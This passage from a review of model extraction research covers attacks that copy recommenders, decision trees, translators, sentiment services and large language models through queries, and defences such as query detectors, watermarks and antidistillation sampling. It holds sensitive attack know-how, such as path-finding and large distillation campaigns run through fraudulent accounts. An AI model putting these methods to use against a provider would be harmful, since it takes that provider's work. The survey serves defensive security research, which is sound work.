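Random histories averaged 0.627, compared with 0.565 for the 2021 method, but only because of the results on beauty products. On Steam, the 2021 method did better against all three recommenders. Zhao and colleagues traced the problem on beauty products by counting the items that had not yet appeared in any recommendation. With the 2021 method, almost no new items appeared after 50 rounds, so the histories kept covering the same part of a very large catalogue.

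The language model contributes less than the paper's title suggests. Letting it choose the items raised average agreement by 0.03 over the 2021 method, and adding the random histories raised it by another 0.10. The paper doesn't report a test of the 2021 method with the same random histories mixed in. That combination might do nearly as well. The language model is cheap, though. One attack on the beauty products cost $7.69 when the model chose five items at a time, and about $38 when it chose one at a time.

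The random-history results are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Random histories gave 0.701 agreement against the BERT4Rec recommender on beauty products in this study, but 0.043 in the 2021 study. Zhang and Liu reran the 2021 methods in *Few-Shot Model Extraction Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) and got 0.051. The reason for the difference is unclear. In all three studies, random histories beat the 2021 method against NARM on beauty products, but only Zhao and colleagues found that random histories did better on average across all nine cases.

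Zhang and Liu give the attacker up to 10% of the victim's real histories. The attacker uses them to train two small helper models, not the surrogate. One predicts which recommended item a user would choose, and the other predicts when a user would ignore the list and take something else from the catalogue. When the second model predicts that the user would ignore the list, the attacker adds a random item.

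This raised average agreement from 0.570 with the 2021 method to 0.643. The gain was again largest on beauty products, from 0.352 to 0.514. In a separate comparison, 1% of the real data worked almost as well as 10%, with averages of 0.630 and 0.640. For beauty products, 1% is about 400 users. Zhang and Liu don't address how an attacker would get these histories. Their method and LLM4MEA both include items that the victim doesn't recommend, and both help most where the catalogue is largest.

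### Finding the leaves of a decision tree

An attacker can choose queries more freely for categorical tables than for text, because the attacker can list every category and almost any combination is a valid input, whereas few word sequences are natural sentences. If a table has few possible rows, the attacker can query all of them. Nursery, a standard test table of nursery-school applications, has eight categorical columns and only 12,960 possible rows. Labels for all of them would cost about $1.30 at Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per query.

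Larger tables need a search, and Tramèr and colleagues designed one for decision trees called path-finding. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Many services return a label with a confidence score, and if no two leaves have the same pair, the pair identifies the leaf that the input reached. The attacker changes one feature at a time and checks whether the input reaches a different leaf.

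Suppose a bank's decision tree uses three columns: housing (owns, rents, lives rent-free), job (salaried, self-employed, unemployed) and purpose of the loan (car, furniture, education, repairs). These columns allow 36 possible rows, and the tree has four leaves.

| Leaf | Who reaches it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Home owners | approve, 0.92 |
| B | Non-owners with a salary | approve, 0.74 |
| C | Non-owners without a salary who want a loan for education | refuse, 0.61 |
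| D | Non-owners without a salary who want any other loan | refuse, 0.88 |

The attacker starts with a row describing a salaried home owner who wants a car. The first query reaches leaf A, and the attacker uses seven more to try every other value of each column. Only the changes in housing lead to a new leaf, so leaf A depends on housing alone. The attacker then repeats the procedure from a row in the new leaf, skipping any queries already sent.

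| Leaf explored | Starting row | New queries | New leaf found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | owns, salaried, car | 8 | B |
| B | rents, salaried, car | 5 | D |
| D | rents, self-employed, car | 4 | C |
| C | rents, self-employed, education | 3 | none |

That is 20 queries instead of 36. The saving grows quickly with the size of the table. With ten columns of five categories each, path-finding needs at most 41 queries per leaf, while the table has about 9.8 million possible rows. For numerical columns, the attacker finds each cut-off by binary search.

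Some services also accept rows with missing values and answer from the tree node that tests the missing value. The attacker can then start with an empty row and fill in one column at a time. Only the column tested at the root changes the answer, so the attacker can work down the tree from the top.

Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions on eight public trees from BigML, a machine learning service. The table shows four of them. The agreement columns give the figure for test data, then for random inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space.

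| Tree | Leaves | Distinct answers | Queries, full rows | Agreement (test / random) | Queries, blanks allowed | Agreement (test / random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% / 100% | 29,609 | 100% / 100% |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% / 100% | 1,150 | 100% / 100% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% / 86.40% | 4,013 | 100% / 100% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% / 100% | 21,808 | 99.70% / 100% |

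They also ran the German credit attack on BigML's live service, using one account to sell predictions from the tree and another to attack it. Both versions of the attack recovered the tree exactly, in about 17 and 11 minutes.

Amazon's service used logistic regression rather than decision trees, but it also accepted queries with missing values. An attacker can fill in a single column to get an equation with one unknown weight, then repeat this for each category. Copying a model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. The copy agreed with the original on every tested input.

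*TrEEStealer* (2026), an attack that exploits information leaking from protected hardware, still uses path-finding as the baseline and recovers all but one of its test trees more accurately than path-finding does.

Path-finding relies on different leaves returning different answers. The Steak survey tree has 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers, so many changes of leaf don't change the answer. The bank's tree would be much harder to copy if it returned only "approve" or "refuse". Starting from the salaried home owner, all eight queries would return "approve", because a refusal requires changing both housing and job. The attacker would conclude that the bank approves everybody. Tramèr and colleagues did not test trees that return only labels.

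### When the service explains its answers

A counterfactual explanation can reveal the missing combination. It describes the most similar input that would have received a different label, for example "you would have got the loan if you had a salaried job". *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses these explanations to reconstruct trees when the model otherwise returns only labels.

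In their attack, the attacker requests the label and nearest counterfactual of a point in the middle of the input space, splits the space wherever the two inputs differ, and repeats the request inside each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it must have the same label. For the salaried home owner, the nearest refused applicant might be a self-employed person who rents. In a simplified version, the attacker then checks three groups: owners, non-owners with a salary, and non-owners without one. None of them contains a counterfactual, so four requests determine the label of all 36 rows. The copy doesn't separate leaves C and D, but both lead to refusal.

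Khouna and colleagues prove that the copy always ends up giving the same label as the victim. But the number of requests can grow quickly when a tree uses many features. Twenty cut-offs spread evenly over two features divide the space into at most 121 cells, but over five features they can create 3,125. The paper also proves that no other method that repeatedly divides the space has a better worst-case guarantee when its number of requests is compared with the number needed by an attacker who already knows the tree and only has to verify it.

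In experiments on public tables, including census incomes and German credit, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. It also copied random forests, whose output combines the votes of many trees and doesn't identify an individual leaf. The number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes in the forest, probably because the trees in a large forest overlap.

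The comparison with path-finding is uneven because one counterfactual carries far more information than a label with a score. The attack needs the service to find the best possible counterfactual within any region the attacker names, which real explanation services rarely offer, as Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE*. Attackers can also train a surrogate on less exact counterfactuals. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, cites a study in which 1,000 queries gave about 93% agreement on the census table.

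More common explanations list the features that mattered most to a prediction. Two widely used tools, SHAP and LIME, produce them. SHAP gives each feature a share of the credit for the prediction. LIME fits a simple model around the input and also reports a range for each numerical feature, such as "rainfall between 60 and 95 mm". Autolycus, an attack published in 2024, uses either tool to decide what to send next. It starts with one or five real rows per class, changes the three most important features one at a time, sends the altered rows to the victim model and repeats the process from those rows. With LIME, it places each new value just outside the reported range. It then trains a surrogate model of the same type as the victim.

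### What the explanations contribute

Autolycus works well on some tables, but its original tests don't show whether the explanations are the reason. Magara and colleagues tested the attack's components separately, using six tables and five types of model.

They first replaced the feature ranking with a random choice of features. This made almost no difference on average over all 30 combinations, with the SHAP ranking 0.16 percentage points worse than random choice and the LIME ranking 0.64 points worse. Individual combinations showed large differences in both directions. On Mushroom, a table with only categorical columns, the SHAP ranking was 9.8 points better than random choice for a decision tree and 11.2 points worse for logistic regression.

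LIME's ranges were more useful. They raised agreement by 6.7 points on average, and by 41 points for logistic regression on a table of crops and growing conditions. The ranges come from LIME's background data, not from the victim model. By default, LIME divides each column at its quartiles, the values that split the data into four equal parts. An attacker with similar data can compute nearly the same quartiles, and in 12 controlled comparisons these worked as well as LIME's own. On the crop table, one row per class was enough data.

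Their own attack, Cutpurse, therefore never asks for explanations. It works in three stages:

- It mixes values from known rows to make new ones, keeping those that differ most from what it already has.
- It takes two rows with different labels and searches between them for the point where the label changes, using eight queries per pair.
- It changes random features of the resulting rows, placing numerical values next to its own quartiles.

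The table gives agreement with the victim, averaged over the five types of model. The budget was 1,000 queries, or 100 for the breast cancer dataset. The first column is for an attack that changes randomly chosen features and doesn't use explanations or quartiles.

| Table | Columns | Random changes | Autolycus with LIME | Cutpurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 7 numerical | 50.9% | 77.5% | 82.3% |
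| Handwritten digits | 16 numerical | 52.9% | 59.5% | 72.4% |
| Breast cancer | 30 numerical | 72.3% | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| Census incomes | 3 numerical, 8 categorical | 79.5% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| Nursery | 8 categorical | 84.9% | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| Mushroom | 21 categorical | 72.2% | 78.2% | 76.8% |

Cutpurse beats Autolycus by 6.9 points on the four tables with numerical columns but trails it by 2.5 points on the two without any. Categorical columns cause the same problem as text. The experiments code categories as whole numbers, so "car" might be 1, "furniture" 2 and "education" 3. A quartile of 2.5 then depends on the order of the categories, and there are no values between "furniture" and "education" to search. For categorical columns, Cutpurse can only copy a value from one of the two rows. Magara and colleagues say it isn't meant for purely categorical tables.

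On those tables, even random changes come within 6 points of the better attack. All these attacks start from at least one real row per class, and the attacker knows the victim's type of model. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker who has neither would do.

### When test data misses a branch

Oksuz and colleagues warn that a copied tree can agree closely with the original on ordinary test data and still miss whole branches. Suppose that only 3% of the bank's applicants neither own a home nor have a salary. The copy that approves everybody would agree with the bank's tree on 97% of real applications, but it would be wrong on 16 of the 36 possible rows and would lack every branch that leads to a refusal.

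They recommend that studies claiming to have recovered a model completely also test on inputs drawn evenly from the whole space, as Khouna and colleagues did. The copy of the Steak survey tree agreed with the original on 92.45% of test data but only 86.40% of random inputs. The spam tree showed the opposite pattern, with its copy matching the original on every random input but only 87.20% of real e-mails, presumably because real e-mails fall into leaves that cover a tiny part of the input space. Agreement on real e-mails would matter most to an attacker who wants a free spam filter, while one looking for unusual inputs that slip past a model also needs the rare branches.

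Random inputs are a much worse test for text than for tables. A random row of the loan table could describe a real applicant, so a wrong answer on that row is a real error. But a random string of words is almost never a sentence, and even Krishna and colleagues' separately trained victims often gave different answers for such strings. A surrogate could therefore fail on random strings and still match the victim on real questions.

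## Evidence from live services and tests of defences

The researchers themselves trained nearly all the victims described so far, so they knew each victim's training data and no provider was trying to stop them. The exceptions include Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on BigML and Amazon, Dai and colleagues' trial with ChatGPT, and the attack on GPT-5.4 as a grader of answers. Two other studies copied commercial services for translation and sentiment analysis.

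### Copying commercial translators

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and the translation company Systran. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences from a public collection and trained new models on the German translations, which the services returned without probabilities.

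The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The news sentences resemble the queries, while the talks are a different kind of text.

| Service | News: service | News: surrogate | Talks: service | Talks: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
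| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

They also copied Google's Nepali-to-English service, using about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and two million from other web pages. The surrogate scored 22.0, compared with 22.1 for Google and 15.1 for the best public system.

All these queries were existing sentences. To test how much the kind of sentence matters, Wallace and colleagues trained their own victim model on transcripts of talks, where it scored 34.6. A surrogate trained on the victim's translations of the same transcripts scored 34.4, and one trained on its translations of three times as many sentences from the European Parliament scored 33.9. Using text from a different domain therefore lowered the score only slightly. One likely reason is that a translated sentence carries far more information than a class label.

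The surrogates also matched this victim more closely than did a second model with the same design and training data but a different random seed. Krishna and colleagues had found the opposite on real SQuAD questions.

Wallace and colleagues then used the surrogates to find inputs that the live services would mistranslate, with a search similar to HotFlip. They tried the 50 top-ranked replacement tokens at each position and found that trying at least ten was critical, so the gradient's ranking alone was not enough.

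In one example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google translate the temperature as "22°C", a comfortable room temperature. Between 12% and 23% of the changes that made a surrogate mistranslate a chosen word had the same effect on the live service. The researchers reported the problem to all three companies.

### Using commercial sentiment services as labellers

Xu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Student Surpasses Teacher*, sent sentences from film reviews and financial documents to Google's and IBM's sentiment services. They trained BERT surrogates on the returned scores and tested the surrogates against human labels.

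| Text | Queries per service | Service | Estimated cost | Service's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 9,613 | Google | $5 | 84.62% | 88.26% |
| Film reviews | 9,613 | IBM | free | 87.26% | 89.17% |
| Film reviews | 9,613 | Both | $5 | – | 89.75% |
| Financial documents | 1,968 | Google | free | 68.35% | 83.85% |
| Financial documents | 1,968 | IBM | free | 58.73% | 85.01% |
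| Financial documents | 1,968 | Both | free | – | 89.82% |

Every surrogate was more accurate than the service it learned from. Xu and colleagues explain that the surrogates had adapted to the kind of text in the test, while the services had not been built specifically for it. Each query count equals the total number of training, development and test sentences, so they presumably used some queries only to measure the service's accuracy.

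Human labels would have been better, especially for the financial documents, where a BERT model trained on human labels reached 97.72%. But Xu and colleagues estimate that human labelling would have cost about $98 for the financial documents and $481 for the film reviews.

These surrogates classify text well but are not close copies of the services. The surrogate of IBM's service was 26 percentage points more accurate than the service on the financial sentences, so the two agreed on at most 74% of them. The attacker also started with real text from the task. The results therefore show that a company can use a rival's service to cheaply label text it already has, but they are weak evidence about an attacker who has to invent queries.

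Estimates of the cost of querying live services vary widely. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their English-to-German data cost as little as $10. Xu and colleagues, who also copied translation systems, estimated $6,822 for Google's translations of two million legal sentences, assuming one account collected them all in a day.

### What one developer saw

Large language model developers have also reported attempts to copy their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns against its Claude models, which the company attributes to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic says the campaigns generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account, and that MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges.

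The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. In Anthropic's approximate example of a query, the user instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many honest customers might write something similar. The company says the campaigns were recognisable by their pattern, in which variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some prompts were requests to grade answers against a list of criteria, much as in the attack on language-model judges.

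This is the company's own account, and it doesn't measure how much the other developers' models improved. It is better evidence of what large-scale queries look like than of how well they work. The prompts it describes are fluent and repetitive, unlike strings of random words.

### Detecting nonsense

Many of the queries in the controlled experiments would look odd to a provider. Krishna and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such queries from the victim's output scores and internal representations. They trained it on real examples from the victim's own dataset and fake queries built from Wikipedia text. If the detector flags a query, the service returns a random answer, which is useless for training the surrogate.

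The table shows how often the detector was right on equal numbers of real and fake inputs. The last column is for real inputs with their words shuffled.

| Task | Wikipedia queries | Random words | Shuffled real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.3% | 99.1% | 87.4% |
| SQuAD | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The detector recognised random words even though it was trained only on Wikipedia queries. But all three kinds of fake input are garbled, so the results don't show how well it would detect a film review written by a language model or a sentence taken unchanged from a news site. It may rely on broken grammar and out-of-place words, which such texts lack. The lower score on shuffled MNLI inputs suggests that detection can become harder when fake inputs use the same vocabulary as real ones.

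A detector that learns what real text looks like from the victim's training data may also flag unusual text from honest customers, such as a nurse's shorthand, a learner's English or a financial document sent to a service built for film reviews. The customer would then receive a random answer with no sign that it was random. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend this defence only for tasks where an attacker can't easily collect real queries, such as inference between two sentences.

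Even a small error rate can affect many customers. If 100 of every 100,000 queries came from an attacker, and the detector classified 99.3% of both the attacker's and customers' queries correctly, it would flag 99 of the attacker's queries and about 700 from customers.

### Declining to answer

A less drastic option is to use a victim model that can return "no answer". Krishna and colleagues tested this with SQuAD 2.0, a version of the dataset in which about a third of the questions are unanswerable. The victim returned "no answer" for 97.2% of the random-word questions and 78.6% of the Wikipedia ones. The table gives F1 scores on real questions.

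| Model | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 78.8 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| Surrogate, random words | 70.9 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| Surrogate, Wikipedia | 61.1 | 67.6 | 64.3 |

The random-word surrogate had few examples of how to find an answer, and it did badly on answerable questions. On the original SQuAD, the same kind of attack had reached 79.1. The defence does little harm to honest customers, because "no answer" is often the right reply to a meaningless question. However, the attacker can see which questions got no answer, so Krishna and colleagues expect the defence to slow an attack rather than stop it. It also does not protect against sensible questions that the victim can answer.

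### Marking and distorting the answers

A provider can also alter its answers without judging the queries. Krishna and colleagues tested a watermark in which the provider gives wrong answers to a randomly chosen 0.1% of queries and records both the queries and the answers. For MNLI, that is about 393 of the attacker's 392,702 queries. If a suspicious model later gives the same wrong answers to the same inputs, it was probably trained on the provider's answers.

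A surrogate trained in the usual way on watermarked MNLI answers repeated 52.8% of the planted errors, and one trained for longer repeated 87.2%. A surrogate trained on unmarked answers gave the same wrong answers only 2.8% of the time. The watermark lowered accuracy on real inputs by at most one point.

This method should work equally well for nonsense and fluent text. But it only helps the owner recognise a copy afterwards, and the owner must be able to query the suspected model. An attacker who expects a watermark may also be able to weaken it. The provider also deliberately gives one wrong answer in every thousand, including to honest customers.

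Xu and colleagues added random noise to the scores of a sentiment classifier they had trained. The largest amount of noise lowered the victim's accuracy on film reviews from 87.9% to 78.1%, but the surrogate's only from 90.4% to 88.0%. The noise partly averages out when a surrogate trains on thousands of answers, but a customer who sends one review gets the full error. Returning only the label lowered the accuracy of surrogates trained on a single victim by 0 to 2.3 points and did not affect the victim's accuracy.

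Wallace and colleagues proposed defending translation models by choosing wording that would mislead a surrogate's training. Their victim generated 100 alternative translations of each sentence, discarded those too different from its original translation, and picked the one expected to push the surrogate's weights furthest in the wrong direction. In one setting, this lowered the surrogate's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the victim's from 34.6 to 33.8. The defence also needs much more computation, and they tested it only on a victim they had trained.

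### Measuring the distance between queries

Other detectors look at a customer's whole series of queries. The best known is PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, tested on image classifiers. For each new image $x_i$, it finds the distance to the closest earlier image that received the same label. In simplified form, this is

$$d_{\min}(x_i)=\min_{j<i,\;f(x_j)=f(x_i)}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert_2 .$$

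Juuti and colleagues expected these distances to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, for ordinary customers. Once PRADA has 100 distances, it starts to calculate a standard statistic that measures how closely they fit this curve, and it raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

The defence is suited to detecting attacks that alter images by a fixed step. When Papernot and colleagues' attack raises or lowers all $n$ pixels of an image by $\lambda$, the new image lies exactly $\lambda\sqrt n$ from the original, which is 2.8 for a 784-pixel digit image with $\lambda=0.1$. Hundreds of altered images therefore produce a spike in the distances at or near 2.8, which doesn't fit a bell curve.

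PRADA detected this attack after 120 queries to a digit classifier, only 20 of which were altered images. On traffic signs, it detected the attack almost as soon as the altered images began. With suitable settings, it raised no false alarms on digits and very few on most traffic-sign tests.

But legitimate users can also send related queries. When Juuti and colleagues simulated a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approached, the distances between queries fitted a bell curve less well, and the detector's strictest setting caused many false alarms. They also estimated that an attacker who knew how the detector worked could avoid it by sending three to ten additional queries for each one the attack needed.

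The idea is harder to apply to text selected from a pool, because sentences from a source such as Wikipedia have no step size and the distances between them need not form a spike. The same limitation exists for images. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, PRADA works against altered images but is unsuited to attacks that send photographs from another collection or images from a generator.

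PRADA also needs a distance measure suited to the type of input. For text, a provider could count the words that differ between two queries or compare their embeddings. Either measure might reveal a customer who sends many slightly edited versions of one sentence, but a writer testing different headlines would produce the same pattern. Krishna and colleagues' MNLI queries might not show this pattern, because the similar sentences are the premise and hypothesis within a single query.

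### Ten defences tested together

Liu and colleagues tested PRADA on text in their October 2026 benchmark, using distances between sentence embeddings, and compared it with two other query detectors. MMD checks whether a batch of queries is distributed differently from ordinary traffic, and SEAT looks for unusual similarity between pairs of queries. The victim was a language model with 72 billion parameters that returned only text.

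The detectors examined 1,000 queries from each of two attacks, in batches of 50. SeqKD selects its queries from a pool that is 80% real prompts to chatbots. QEDKS starts with three questions and builds the other 997 from templates and follow-ups to the victim's answers.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
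| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

In this test, MMD and SEAT caught every batch of constructed queries but almost none of the selected ones. PRADA was useless against both. The constructed queries may have been easier to detect because they repeated templates and covered a narrow range of subjects, which questions written by a language model need not do. The test included only four ordinary batches, so it gives little evidence of how often these detectors would wrongly flag honest customers.

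Three other defences change the victim's answers to make them less useful for training. The best known is antidistillation sampling, proposed in 2025. Diao, Gai and colleagues explain in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) that it steers the victim towards tokens that increase a surrogate's error on later tasks. DOGe also changes how the victim generates text, while Trace Rewriting rewrites each complete answer before releasing it. The table shows the surrogates' average accuracy on six tasks. SODA uses the same queries as SeqKD but trains the surrogate to prefer the victim's answers to its own.

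| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| SODA | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

QEDKS lost 3.5 points under antidistillation sampling. Every other change was about one point or less, and two surrogates did slightly better with a defence than without one.

Liu and colleagues also tested three watermarks designed to survive in a surrogate trained on marked answers, but none gave reliable evidence. The test for one of them, Radioactivity, gives the probability of seeing such a strong signal by chance. This was about 1 in 40 million for the QEDKS surrogate trained on marked answers, and practically the same for a surrogate trained on unmarked answers. An owner relying on this test could therefore claim to have found a watermark that was not there.

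The tenth defence, DuFFin, gives a suspected model multiple-choice questions and measures how often it agrees with the victim, without altering the victim's answers. In the benchmark, the three extracted surrogates agreed with the victim on 25% to 47% of 508 questions, while four models that had not been extracted from it agreed on 28% to 71%. The highest figure came from a smaller public model in the victim's family, which is a demanding comparison. However, a test that can't distinguish a related model from an extracted one would be weak evidence in a dispute.

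### Making extra accounts less useful

Detectors that examine one account at a time can miss an attack spread over many accounts. In May 2026, Diao and colleagues proposed LADS (lossless anti-distillation sampling), a defence that makes answers collected through different accounts less varied, without trying to identify attackers.

A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, so two people who ask the same question get different answers. LADS groups questions by meaning and counts how often each account has asked a question from each group. The group and the count determine the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random numbers. The example below uses invented seeds.

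| Account | Question about | Account's count for this group | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fractions | 1 | 17 |
| A | fractions | 2 | 52 |
| B | fractions | 1 | 17 |
| B | triangles | 1 | 88 |

Account A gets a different seed each time, so its answers are as varied as before. Account B's first question about fractions gets the same seed as account A's first, so if the two questions are similar, the answers probably will be too. An attacker who controls both accounts gains little from the second.

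Diao and colleagues bound the gap between a student's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. With $K$ accounts that each collect $T$ independent answers, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. In the simplest case, where every account makes the same request, LADS changes this to $1/\sqrt T$, which makes the bound about seven times as large with 50 accounts. When the questions fall into $N$ groups, the main term becomes $1/\sqrt{NT}$, so the protection weakens as an attacker covers more subjects.

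In the test on text, a model with 397 billion parameters answered ten differently worded versions of each question, and smaller student models were trained on the answers. Versions in the same group shared a seed with 70% probability, to allow for mistakes in the grouping. GSM8K and MATH are collections of mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary answers | Answers under LADS |
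|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% |

LADS reduced the students' gains by between 19% and 44%. Most of the answer-changing defences in Liu and colleagues' benchmark had a smaller effect, but the experiments used different models and tasks. The test also favoured LADS by including ten versions of every question, because LADS's effect depends on similar questions arriving through different accounts. If an attacker asked more varied questions, LADS would probably reduce their gains less.

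Diao and colleagues note that honest organisations that send similar questions from many accounts, such as those running large academic evaluations, would also get less varied answers. They suggest giving such users separate access. LADS also depends on coordinating random choices in the victim model's answers, so it could not protect a sentiment classifier that always returns the same scores for the same review.
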